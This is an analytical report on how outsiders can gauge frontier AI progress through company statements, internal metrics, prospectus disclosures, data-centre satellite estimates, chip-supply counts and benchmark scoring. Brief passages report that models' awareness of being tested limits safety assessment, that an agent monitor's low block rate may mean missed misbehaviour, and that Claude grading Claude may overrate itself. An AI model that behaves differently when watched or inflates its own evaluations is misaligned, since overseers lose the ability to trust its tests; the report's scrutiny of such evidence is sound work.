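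Ezell and Bucknall's proposed remedies include mandatory experiments, limits on confidentiality and protection for whistleblowers. Even a list of the tests each developer has run would help with Dye's problem, because the public would know which results were missing. To limit the commercial harm of disclosure, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending commercially sensitive details only to governments, and sharing other developers' safety information only with developers that contribute their own. Neither scheme ensures that the reports are true. For that reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends "trust but verify", in which companies contribute what they know and independent parties check it.

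### Warnings from people who sell the product

When a company leader warns about future AI systems, nobody can check the warning at the time. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and offers no proof. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information, but becomes vaguer as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

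Suppose a leader knows how fast AI is advancing on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and wants the public to believe a figure 10 points too high. If he named exact figures, the public would subtract 10, he would add another 10, and soon the public could learn nothing from his figures. But he can still convey some information with two vague messages. If he says "slow" when the truth is below 30 and "fast" when it is above, the public estimates 15 when it hears "slow" and 65 when it hears "fast". At exactly 30, he wants the public to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so he has no reason to prefer one message. Below 30 he prefers "slow", and above 30 he prefers "fast". If he wanted to mislead the public by 25 points or more, the public could learn nothing from anything he said.

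In this model, the public knows which way the speaker wants to push it. When AI companies issue warnings, people disagree even about which way that is. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to future shareholders. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which warned that AI might soon improve itself without much human involvement. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as urging an industrywide pause while it prepared to go public. According to the wording quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic made the milder claim that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down or pause.

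Such warnings can be read as admissions against interest, because companies don't normally tell investors that their product could be catastrophic. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on 12 September, AI shares fell sharply, the Swedish news site Dagens PS reported in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The warnings can also be read as promotion, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, told the BBC that some of them might be "PR and marketing" before the stock-market listings. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reported in 2025 that critics also suspected Amodei of wanting to shut out competitors. Amodei said he spoke more forcefully because powerful systems were getting closer.

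A company's warning is stronger evidence of danger if warnings hurt the company than if they help sell its product. Suppose a listener gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that Anthropic has internal evidence that its next models could do severe harm. If warnings hurt the company, she might expect one 50% of the time when it has such evidence and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a warning should raise her probability to 56%. If warnings help sell the product, she might expect one 60% of the time with the evidence and 50% without it. The ratio is then only 1.2, and a warning should raise her probability to 23%.

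If she finds both readings equally plausible, she should average their probabilities, which gives a 55% chance of a warning with the evidence and a 30% chance without it. The ratio is then 1.8, and she ends up at 31%. Averaging the ratios instead would wrongly give 3.1. A fair chance that the warning is promotion removes most of its value as evidence.

Researchers worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, long before it had shares to sell, which makes a purely commercial motive for its warnings less likely. But this history also makes each new warning less informative, because people who have warned for years would probably have warned again whatever they had recently seen in the laboratory.

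Outsiders can learn more from a company's costly actions than from its statements. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did poorly in safety evaluations. Such a delay would be expensive for a company like Anthropic, which earned more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call, and explained that the call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely. The release is consistent with that explanation, but this also means that Anthropic hadn't yet had to forgo a release because of the call.

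Employees have different incentives from their employers. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, agreed with him and put the risk that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at over 10%. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence of what his colleagues think. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees that month, so if only one in a thousand were alarmed enough to resign publicly, about five would do so.

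### What companies measure about themselves

Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. Almost all of that evidence now comes from releases that CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes as patchy and voluntary.

The oldest such measure is the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Earlier that year, Google engineers had put the share at about half, because they compared characters accepted from AI suggestions with characters typed by hand and ignored pasted text. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

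If people write up to 20% of Anthropic's code and the total has risen eightfold, they could still be writing up to 1.6 times as much as before. That is unremarkable if the eightfold rise is for the whole company, which has grown, but odd if it is for each engineer. Neither figure measures productivity. On Redwood Research's blog, one writer guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code. Another objection on the blog was that AI changes what work a company does, so a share of today's work can't be compared with what people did before.

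In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the role of AI on a scale from AL0 (none) to AL5 (complete autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic estimated that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with none at AL5.

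The jump may exaggerate the underlying change. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, so if many tasks were just short of that level in the spring, a modest improvement could have brought them all up to it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to grade AI's work. If Claude tends to overrate Claude, both figures are too high, though the rise could still be real. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, nevertheless called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development.

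Checking the index would take little work. If human graders with access to the records rated 200 randomly chosen tasks, their estimate would usually be within about six percentage points of the result of rating every task. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises that independent evaluators inside the company will monitor figures like these.

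Anthropic also reported that in August its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Outsiders can't tell from the rate alone whether it is low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses bad behavior.

OpenAI's perplexity data is more technical, but it has the clearest definition. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives results for base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages. OpenAI gives the model text that it kept out of the training data, and records the probability $p_i$ that the model assigned to each token before seeing it. Then

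$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. A recent model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

The text is OpenAI's own code, and Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models. If AI wrote some of that code, newer models might also predict it better for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Mowshowitz adds that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have distorted the trend. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worried that the trend's shape was an artefact of measurement.

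A larger problem is that perplexity doesn't measure what happens after pre-training. Mowshowitz notes that, by this measure, OpenAI made little progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time its models learned to reason at length and improved enormously, and an outsider who followed only perplexity would have missed most of that improvement.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran the test on its MAI-2 Base model with the same text and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Sharing the test makes it easier for others to notice flaws in it, though Microsoft's result doesn't verify OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos*, an article on the Spanish site Xataka, suggests that OpenAI also wanted publicity and a chance to set the industry's standard. OpenAI could have those motives and still report accurate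 scores.

Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be, so almost any impressive result at that level would seem to confirm the prediction. He is more specific about why OpenAI accelerated in 2026, crediting mostly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation to a smaller extent. This explanation deserves more weight than the prediction because a company that wanted to advertise self-improving AI would have had reason to claim the opposite.

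For each measure, the table lists one finding that would show the number is wrong, and another that would weaken what people infer from it even if the number is right.

| Measure | The number would be wrong if ... | It would mean less if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | an audit traced much less of the merged code to AI | output rose eightfold but experiments and releases came no faster |
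| R&D Automation Index | human graders who didn't know the month put far fewer tasks at AL4 | the tasks Claude leads turned out to be minor ones |
| Agent actions blocked | the logs contained many more blocks | harmful actions planted as a test got past the monitor |
| Log-perplexity | outsiders ran the models on the same text and got higher scores | models with lower scores did no better after the same later training |

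### Evidence from a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, which includes its prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something material, which gives the company a reason to be accurate. Anthropic filed its statement publicly on 26 October 2026, after a draft had circulated among investors and journalists in September.

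The press concentrated on the warnings. Anthropic spent about 80 of the draft's 261 pages on risks, while SpaceX had spent 38 of 277, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Legal liability makes such warnings less informative, because shareholders sue over risks that a company failed to mention, and hardly ever over risks that it mentioned needlessly. If Anthropic's lawyers would include a warning of catastrophe 99% of the time when they think the danger is serious, and 90% of the time when they think it is remote, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

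More specific admissions are stronger evidence. Anthropic states that its models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company also warns that new capabilities may be discovered only after release. Bengio and colleagues' review had already made both points, but here Anthropic accepted that they apply to its own products, in a document it could be sued over.

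The most useful sentence about safety in Anthropic's S-1 may be the disclaimer that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anyone who had taken his essay as a sign that Anthropic would slow down by itself should have dropped the idea. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz found the filing's treatment of existential risk brief and muted, and thought the company was downplaying both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic's leaders had sounded more alarmed when they addressed the public.

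The prospectus did add evidence about financial claims, and it let outsiders test earlier press reports. In 2025 Big Technology put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $1.4 billion in March and $3 billion in May. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the filed revenue for the first half of 2025 as $1.2 billion. That is an annual rate of $2.4 billion, which lies between the two press figures and is consistent with them.

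The draft also put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing and cloud capacity at $7.33 billion. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for DeepSeek's chips, that would rent between 280,000 and 560,000 chips for a year. This estimate is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and negotiates its own prices, and it covers serving customers as well as training. Even so, the draft gave outsiders a firmer starting point than any Anthropic blog post had.

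Liability didn't make the filing complete. Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in the first draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing. Meanwhile, newspapers reported commitments of $417 billion to $518 billion, depending on which contracts they counted. On 2 November Anthropic filled in the table with a total of $895.4 billion. The September draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no amount, although that month Anthropic had published an estimate that safety took about 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July.

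Section 11 can also discourage a company from publishing more later. Mowshowitz thinks this may be another reason Anthropic hasn't released its perplexity figures, because shareholders could ask why they weren't in the prospectus and challenge every choice made in calculating them.

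## What can chips, buildings and electricity reveal?

A developer can leave information out of a prospectus, but it can't train a frontier model without large buildings, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Anyone can buy satellite photographs of such a site, and its owner usually needs permits from a local authority. Epoch AI uses these photographs and permits to estimate how many chips a data centre holds. An outsider can then use the chip count to estimate the largest training run the site could support, though the later steps add more error than the earlier ones.

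### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Epoch AI usually first learns that a site exists from news stories, company announcements, social media or other databases, according to its *Methodology*. For example, its analysts learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

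An AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, but it has cooling units with fans around it or on its roof, a row of diesel generators for power cuts, and a substation that connects it to the grid. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. To count the fans, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres or less.

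Permits add details that photographs don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the permit documents often give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Some also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity is a rough guide to how much power the site needs. This method is becoming less reliable because more of the largest AI sites now have much less backup than that.

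Cooling equipment is better evidence of a site's power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity has to be close to power. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how capacity depends on the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

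The next step is to estimate IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the whole facility's power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by another ratio, which it sets at 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. The cooling overhead lies between 1 and that ratio, so the Omaha building has between 175 and 210 MW of IT power.

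The number of chips follows from the power:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as ordinary processors and memory, and the IT overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment in the building. For Nvidia's GB200 systems the two multiply to 1.74. Finally, Epoch AI converts different kinds of chip to a common unit, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them:

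$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

Peak speed is in 8-bit operations per second, and the denominator is the speed of one H100.

Epoch AI estimates the total power of one building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 147 MW. Dividing by 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power. The chips in GB200 systems draw up to about 1,200 watts each, or 2,088 watts with overheads, so the building can run about 50,000 of them. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, which makes 125,000 H100-equivalents. The chip count is sensitive to the power per chip. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 1,000 watts for Nvidia's B200, the type of chip inside these systems, which would give 60,000 chips.

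OpenAI has said which chips it uses at Abilene, but for other sites Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. A wrong guess can distort the estimate of a site's computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, capacity per watt at the record sites rises by about 40% a year, so an analyst who assumed chips a year out of date would underestimate capacity by a factor of about 1.4.

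Even an official chip count can mislead. A GB200 unit contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000 chips.

### How large the errors have been

Epoch AI compared its cooling model's estimates with other reference values where it had them, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates matched almost exactly. These results overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the reference data, and the largest error was higher before the tuning. Based on the product specifications, estimates could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two, depending on how the owner runs the equipment.

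Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is a better guide to accuracy at a new site. For an estimate of 100 MW, there would then be an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW.

The model can also fail completely if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that produced a believable number could have stayed in the database.

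More kinds of evidence make such a mistake easier to catch. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on total power, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Later evidence fits that choice. Saxena (2026), in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*, reported that an executive at Crusoe, the campus's builder, said in September 2026 that it was serving the first 1.2 gigawatts with a mix of grid power and its own gas plant. That is about eight buildings at 147 MW. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Crusoe had already published power figures that Epoch AI used in its research.

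On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. So for every 100 H100-equivalents in the database, there could be between 27 and 233 outside it. Coverage has grown since November 2025, when the database held 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's capacity. Most of the sites are still in the United States. Many sites below 100 MW never make the news, and their combined capacity could be significant. Amazon's standard buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside, and a company that wanted to hide a data centre could copy that design or spread its chips over many small buildings.

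Companies have more often had reason to exaggerate. Fermi America says on its website that Project Matador, a huge data centre with its own power plant, is under construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images show no noticeable activity there for months, and that work has stalled because Fermi has no tenant and so can't raise the money. Satellite images are good for exposing this kind of claim, since a site without buildings has no chips. They are less useful for predicting when a real site will be finished. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre in Tennessee, to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A year later, Epoch put the site at about 1.1 million.

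### Following the chips upstream

Outsiders can also measure a country's or company's computing capacity by counting chips as they leave the factory. Since only a few companies design advanced AI chips, this count can include chips in buildings that nobody has found. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks the main designers, which don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell, though Nvidia discloses the most. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from revenue, so a wrong assumption about prices or product mix would distort the count.

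Sales records can also indicate who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is a harder case. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that it made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's shipments that year at 507,000 Ascend chips of all types, most of them 910Bs. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimates 805,000 and Epoch AI 800,000. Epoch AI takes some of its data on Chinese production from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

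Some of the firmest evidence came from taking chips apart. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others obtained Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and that every one contained processors made by TSMC of Taiwan. Sanctions barred Huawei from buying these processors, but it had acquired about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, Sophgo. An estimate of Huawei's output based only on Chinese factories would therefore have missed most of it.

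The main limit on Huawei's AI chip production is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before American export controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. It estimates that Huawei had used 7.6 million by the end of 2025, counting four stacks for each of 300,000 910B chips and eight for each of 610,000 910Cs, and allowing for the fifth of chips that fail in packaging. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

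This remainder could easily be wrong because it is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, there would be enough left for only 150,000 chips. If it got 90%, there would be enough for 410,000.

Smuggling is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI examined the monthly revenue of two distributors that allegedly smuggle Samsung's memory into China. It treated revenue above their normal level as payment for smuggled HBM, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei. On these assumptions, smuggled memory would supply 80,000 Huawei chips in 2026. At $30 per gigabyte, it would supply only 40,000, and if the extra revenue came from legal sales, it might supply none. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and recommends treating it as a scenario.

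Estimates of smuggled chips are also imprecise. Blablová and Rahman write that China probably received "tens of thousands" of high-performance Nvidia chips illegally in 2024, which could mean 20,000 or 90,000. About a million Nvidia chips arrived legally that year, but most were weaker versions designed to comply with export rules, so smuggled chips made up a larger share of the computing capacity than of the number of chips.

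Epoch AI adds up the sources of memory and estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. Another 430,000 depend on the stockpile, which lasted longer because Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025. About 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the last 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship.

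Those chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also concludes that Huawei is far behind. According to TrendForce's summary of the Council's figures, Huawei would reach only about 4% of Nvidia's total even if it made two million chips in 2026.

An outsider can rely on the broad conclusion even though the smuggling estimate is poor. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, an implausible trade worth over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A change in American policy could affect China's total computing power more than smuggling. The Council estimates that if the United States allowed three million of Nvidia's H200 chips into China in 2026, they would provide more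 computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028.

Analysts can also estimate a country's chip supply from demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips China would need to train its AI models and serve their users. The minimum is about 558,000 H100-equivalents, but the total rises to 2.8 million if the chips do useful work only 20% of the time. Sales estimates can narrow this range. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by March 2026, which together equal about 900,000 H100s. China also has many Nvidia chips, so its total is probably well above ChinaTalk's minimum.

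### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of a campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres known in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The study excluded the northern zone because it has far fewer cooling towers, which suggests that its buildings don't hold powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings had dense cooling, from which the study estimated their IT power at 286 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks: the substation can supply 304 MW, and the backup generators can supply 230 MW.

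A finished building may still be idle, so Cottier and Bye looked for signs of activity. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings had shown such signs by August 2026. For the fourth, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives December as the expected start-up date, based on a local government notice about the building's completion in September and three more months for installing servers.

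Because no image shows the chips, Cottier and Bye estimated the mix of chips from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter use four months after they are sold. They concluded that the three working buildings contain about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

That total also depends on the share of server racks in use, which satellite images can't show. Epoch AI's page on the site lists 216 MW for the four buildings, not 286 MW. The lower figure is about 76% of the higher one, which matches the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger area. If every rack in the AI buildings were in use, the three buildings in operation would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

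To test plausibility, Cottier and Bye note that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold. This comparison would rule out an absurd answer, such as more chips than Huawei ever made. But the same sales estimates determined which chips went into the calculation, so the comparison isn't independent evidence. Epoch AI's figure of $6.4 billion for the cost of the site can't serve as a check either, because it is the estimated power multiplied by a standard price per gigawatt.

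Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and write that Horinger is less than a tenth as large. At the top of their interval, it would be about an eighth as large, which is still far behind but makes the "less than a tenth" claim less certain than it sounds.

The comparison between two sites is also weak evidence about the two countries' total capacity. China could match the United States with many more, smaller data centres, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The production figures are better evidence that China has less computing power, because they cover chips wherever they end up.

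### Who uses the chips, and how well

Even after Epoch AI has estimated a site's capacity, it may not know who is using the chips. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from cloud providers, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how much capacity each of five leading developers uses, and how they divide it between research, training and answering customers' requests. These estimates require evidence about contracts and spending, because a site's fans run the same way whatever the chips are calculating. For Huawei's chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) on ownership assigns every chip to Chinese customers as a group, without naming individual owners.

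Outsiders often can't trace a finished AI model back to the hardware used to make it. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Among the notable developers it examined, only Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had documented training on Huawei's chips.

H100-equivalents also measure chips' theoretical peak performance. Huawei's 910C has 76% of an H100's peak speed, but Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which it reached about 60% of an H100's performance. Large training runs can go much worse. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Satellite images would have shown the same fans and vapour whether the run succeeded or failed.

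### The largest training run a site could support

If a developer devoted a whole site to one training run, the total compute in operations would be

$$C = \text{H100-equivalents} \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Outsiders can't determine the last two factors, utilisation and length, from images and permits, so they have to assume values. For utilisation, Denain and Wu's range of 15% to 35% is a reasonable start, with a middle value of about 23%. For length, they can assume 90 days, with a range of 60 to 135.

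By the same method, dividing Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts by 1.4 gives about 860 MW of IT power. That is enough for 410,000 of the chips in GB200 systems, or about one million H100-equivalents. At 23% utilisation, these chips perform 4.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second. In 90 days they complete 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations, about a thousand times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

To see how the uncertainty grows, write each range as a factor $f_i$ above or below the central value. If the errors are independent and each range has an 80% chance of containing the truth, the combined factor is approximately

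$$f = \exp\sqrt{\sum_i (\ln f_i)^2}$$

The table uses 1.4 for power, which comes from Epoch AI's estimate of its own accuracy. The other values, 1.2 for the conversion to chips and 1.5 each for utilisation and length, are judgements. The last row estimates what a developer actually ran at the site, rather than what the site could support. It assumes the run used between a quarter of the site and all of it, with half as the central value.

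| Quantity | Central estimate | Range if errors are independent | Combined factor | Factor if every error points the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 860 MW | 610 to 1,200 MW | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.0 million | 0.7 to 1.5 million | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Operations per second achieved | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 to 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Largest run the site could support | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 to 7.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 | 3.8 |
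| Run that a developer made there | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.7 to 4.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 | 7.6 |

Better photographs would help only a little. Even if Epoch AI knew the power at Abilene exactly, the combined factor for the largest possible run would fall from 2.0 to about 1.8. Knowing how long the run lasted and how much of the site it used would narrow the estimate in the last row far more, and the developer has records of both.

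OpenAI said that the training run for GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. If they were the chips in Abilene's GB200 systems, 100,000 of them would account for about a quarter of the 1.2 gigawatts and, with the same utilisation and run length, would complete about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. The run may have used many more chips, but probably not the whole 1.2 gigawatts, because Epoch AI had expected the site to pass one gigawatt only in July 2026 and OpenAI released the model in September. The site's capacity isn't a strict upper limit either, since a developer could link several data centres for one run.

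Outsiders can be fairly confident that Astra's training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, because even 100,000 chips running for 60 days at 15% utilisation would perform almost four times that many. But they can't tell from the buildings whether OpenAI used twice as much compute as a competitor.

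## What do tests of released models show, and why do they disagree?

Outsiders can learn far more about a model once its developer releases it, because anyone with an account can test it. Yet careful testers still disagree. In 2026, a reader could find claims, all based on real test results, that the best Chinese model was eight months behind the American frontier, that the best downloadable models were four months behind, and that the American lead had gone.

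### How many scores become one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. Averaging scores from several benchmarks is misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. Exam boards face the same problem when students take different exams. Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, addresses it by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together.

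CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used the simplest version of the method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Nobody can observe either quantity, so a computer searches for the values that make the actual record of successes and failures most probable. Tasks that only the best models solve come out as difficult, and models that solve them come out as able.

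CAISI measures ability on a scale where every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800, and that 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3^2.3). If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time, a gap of 48 percentage points. If V4 Pro solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6% of the time, a gap of less than five points. Two models can therefore get similar scores on an easy benchmark even when their abilities differ this much.

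The formula also assumes that a single number captures a model's ability, so GPT-5.5's advantage in odds should be the same on every task. But the two models tied at 96% on one mathematics competition, while GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32% on a set of hacking challenges. The overall score therefore depends on how much weight each subject gets, and CAISI weights cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. An index with more mathematics and less hacking would put the two models closer together. The published margin of 28 points either way on each score doesn't account for the choice of weights.

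### Eight months or four?

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI published no error range for this lag, but the American frontier's rate of progress gives a rough one. The frontier rose 460 points in about eight and a half months, or 54 points a month, so a 28-point margin of error in V4 Pro's score corresponds to about half a month. Chance errors in that score can't explain why anyone else would estimate a lag of four months.

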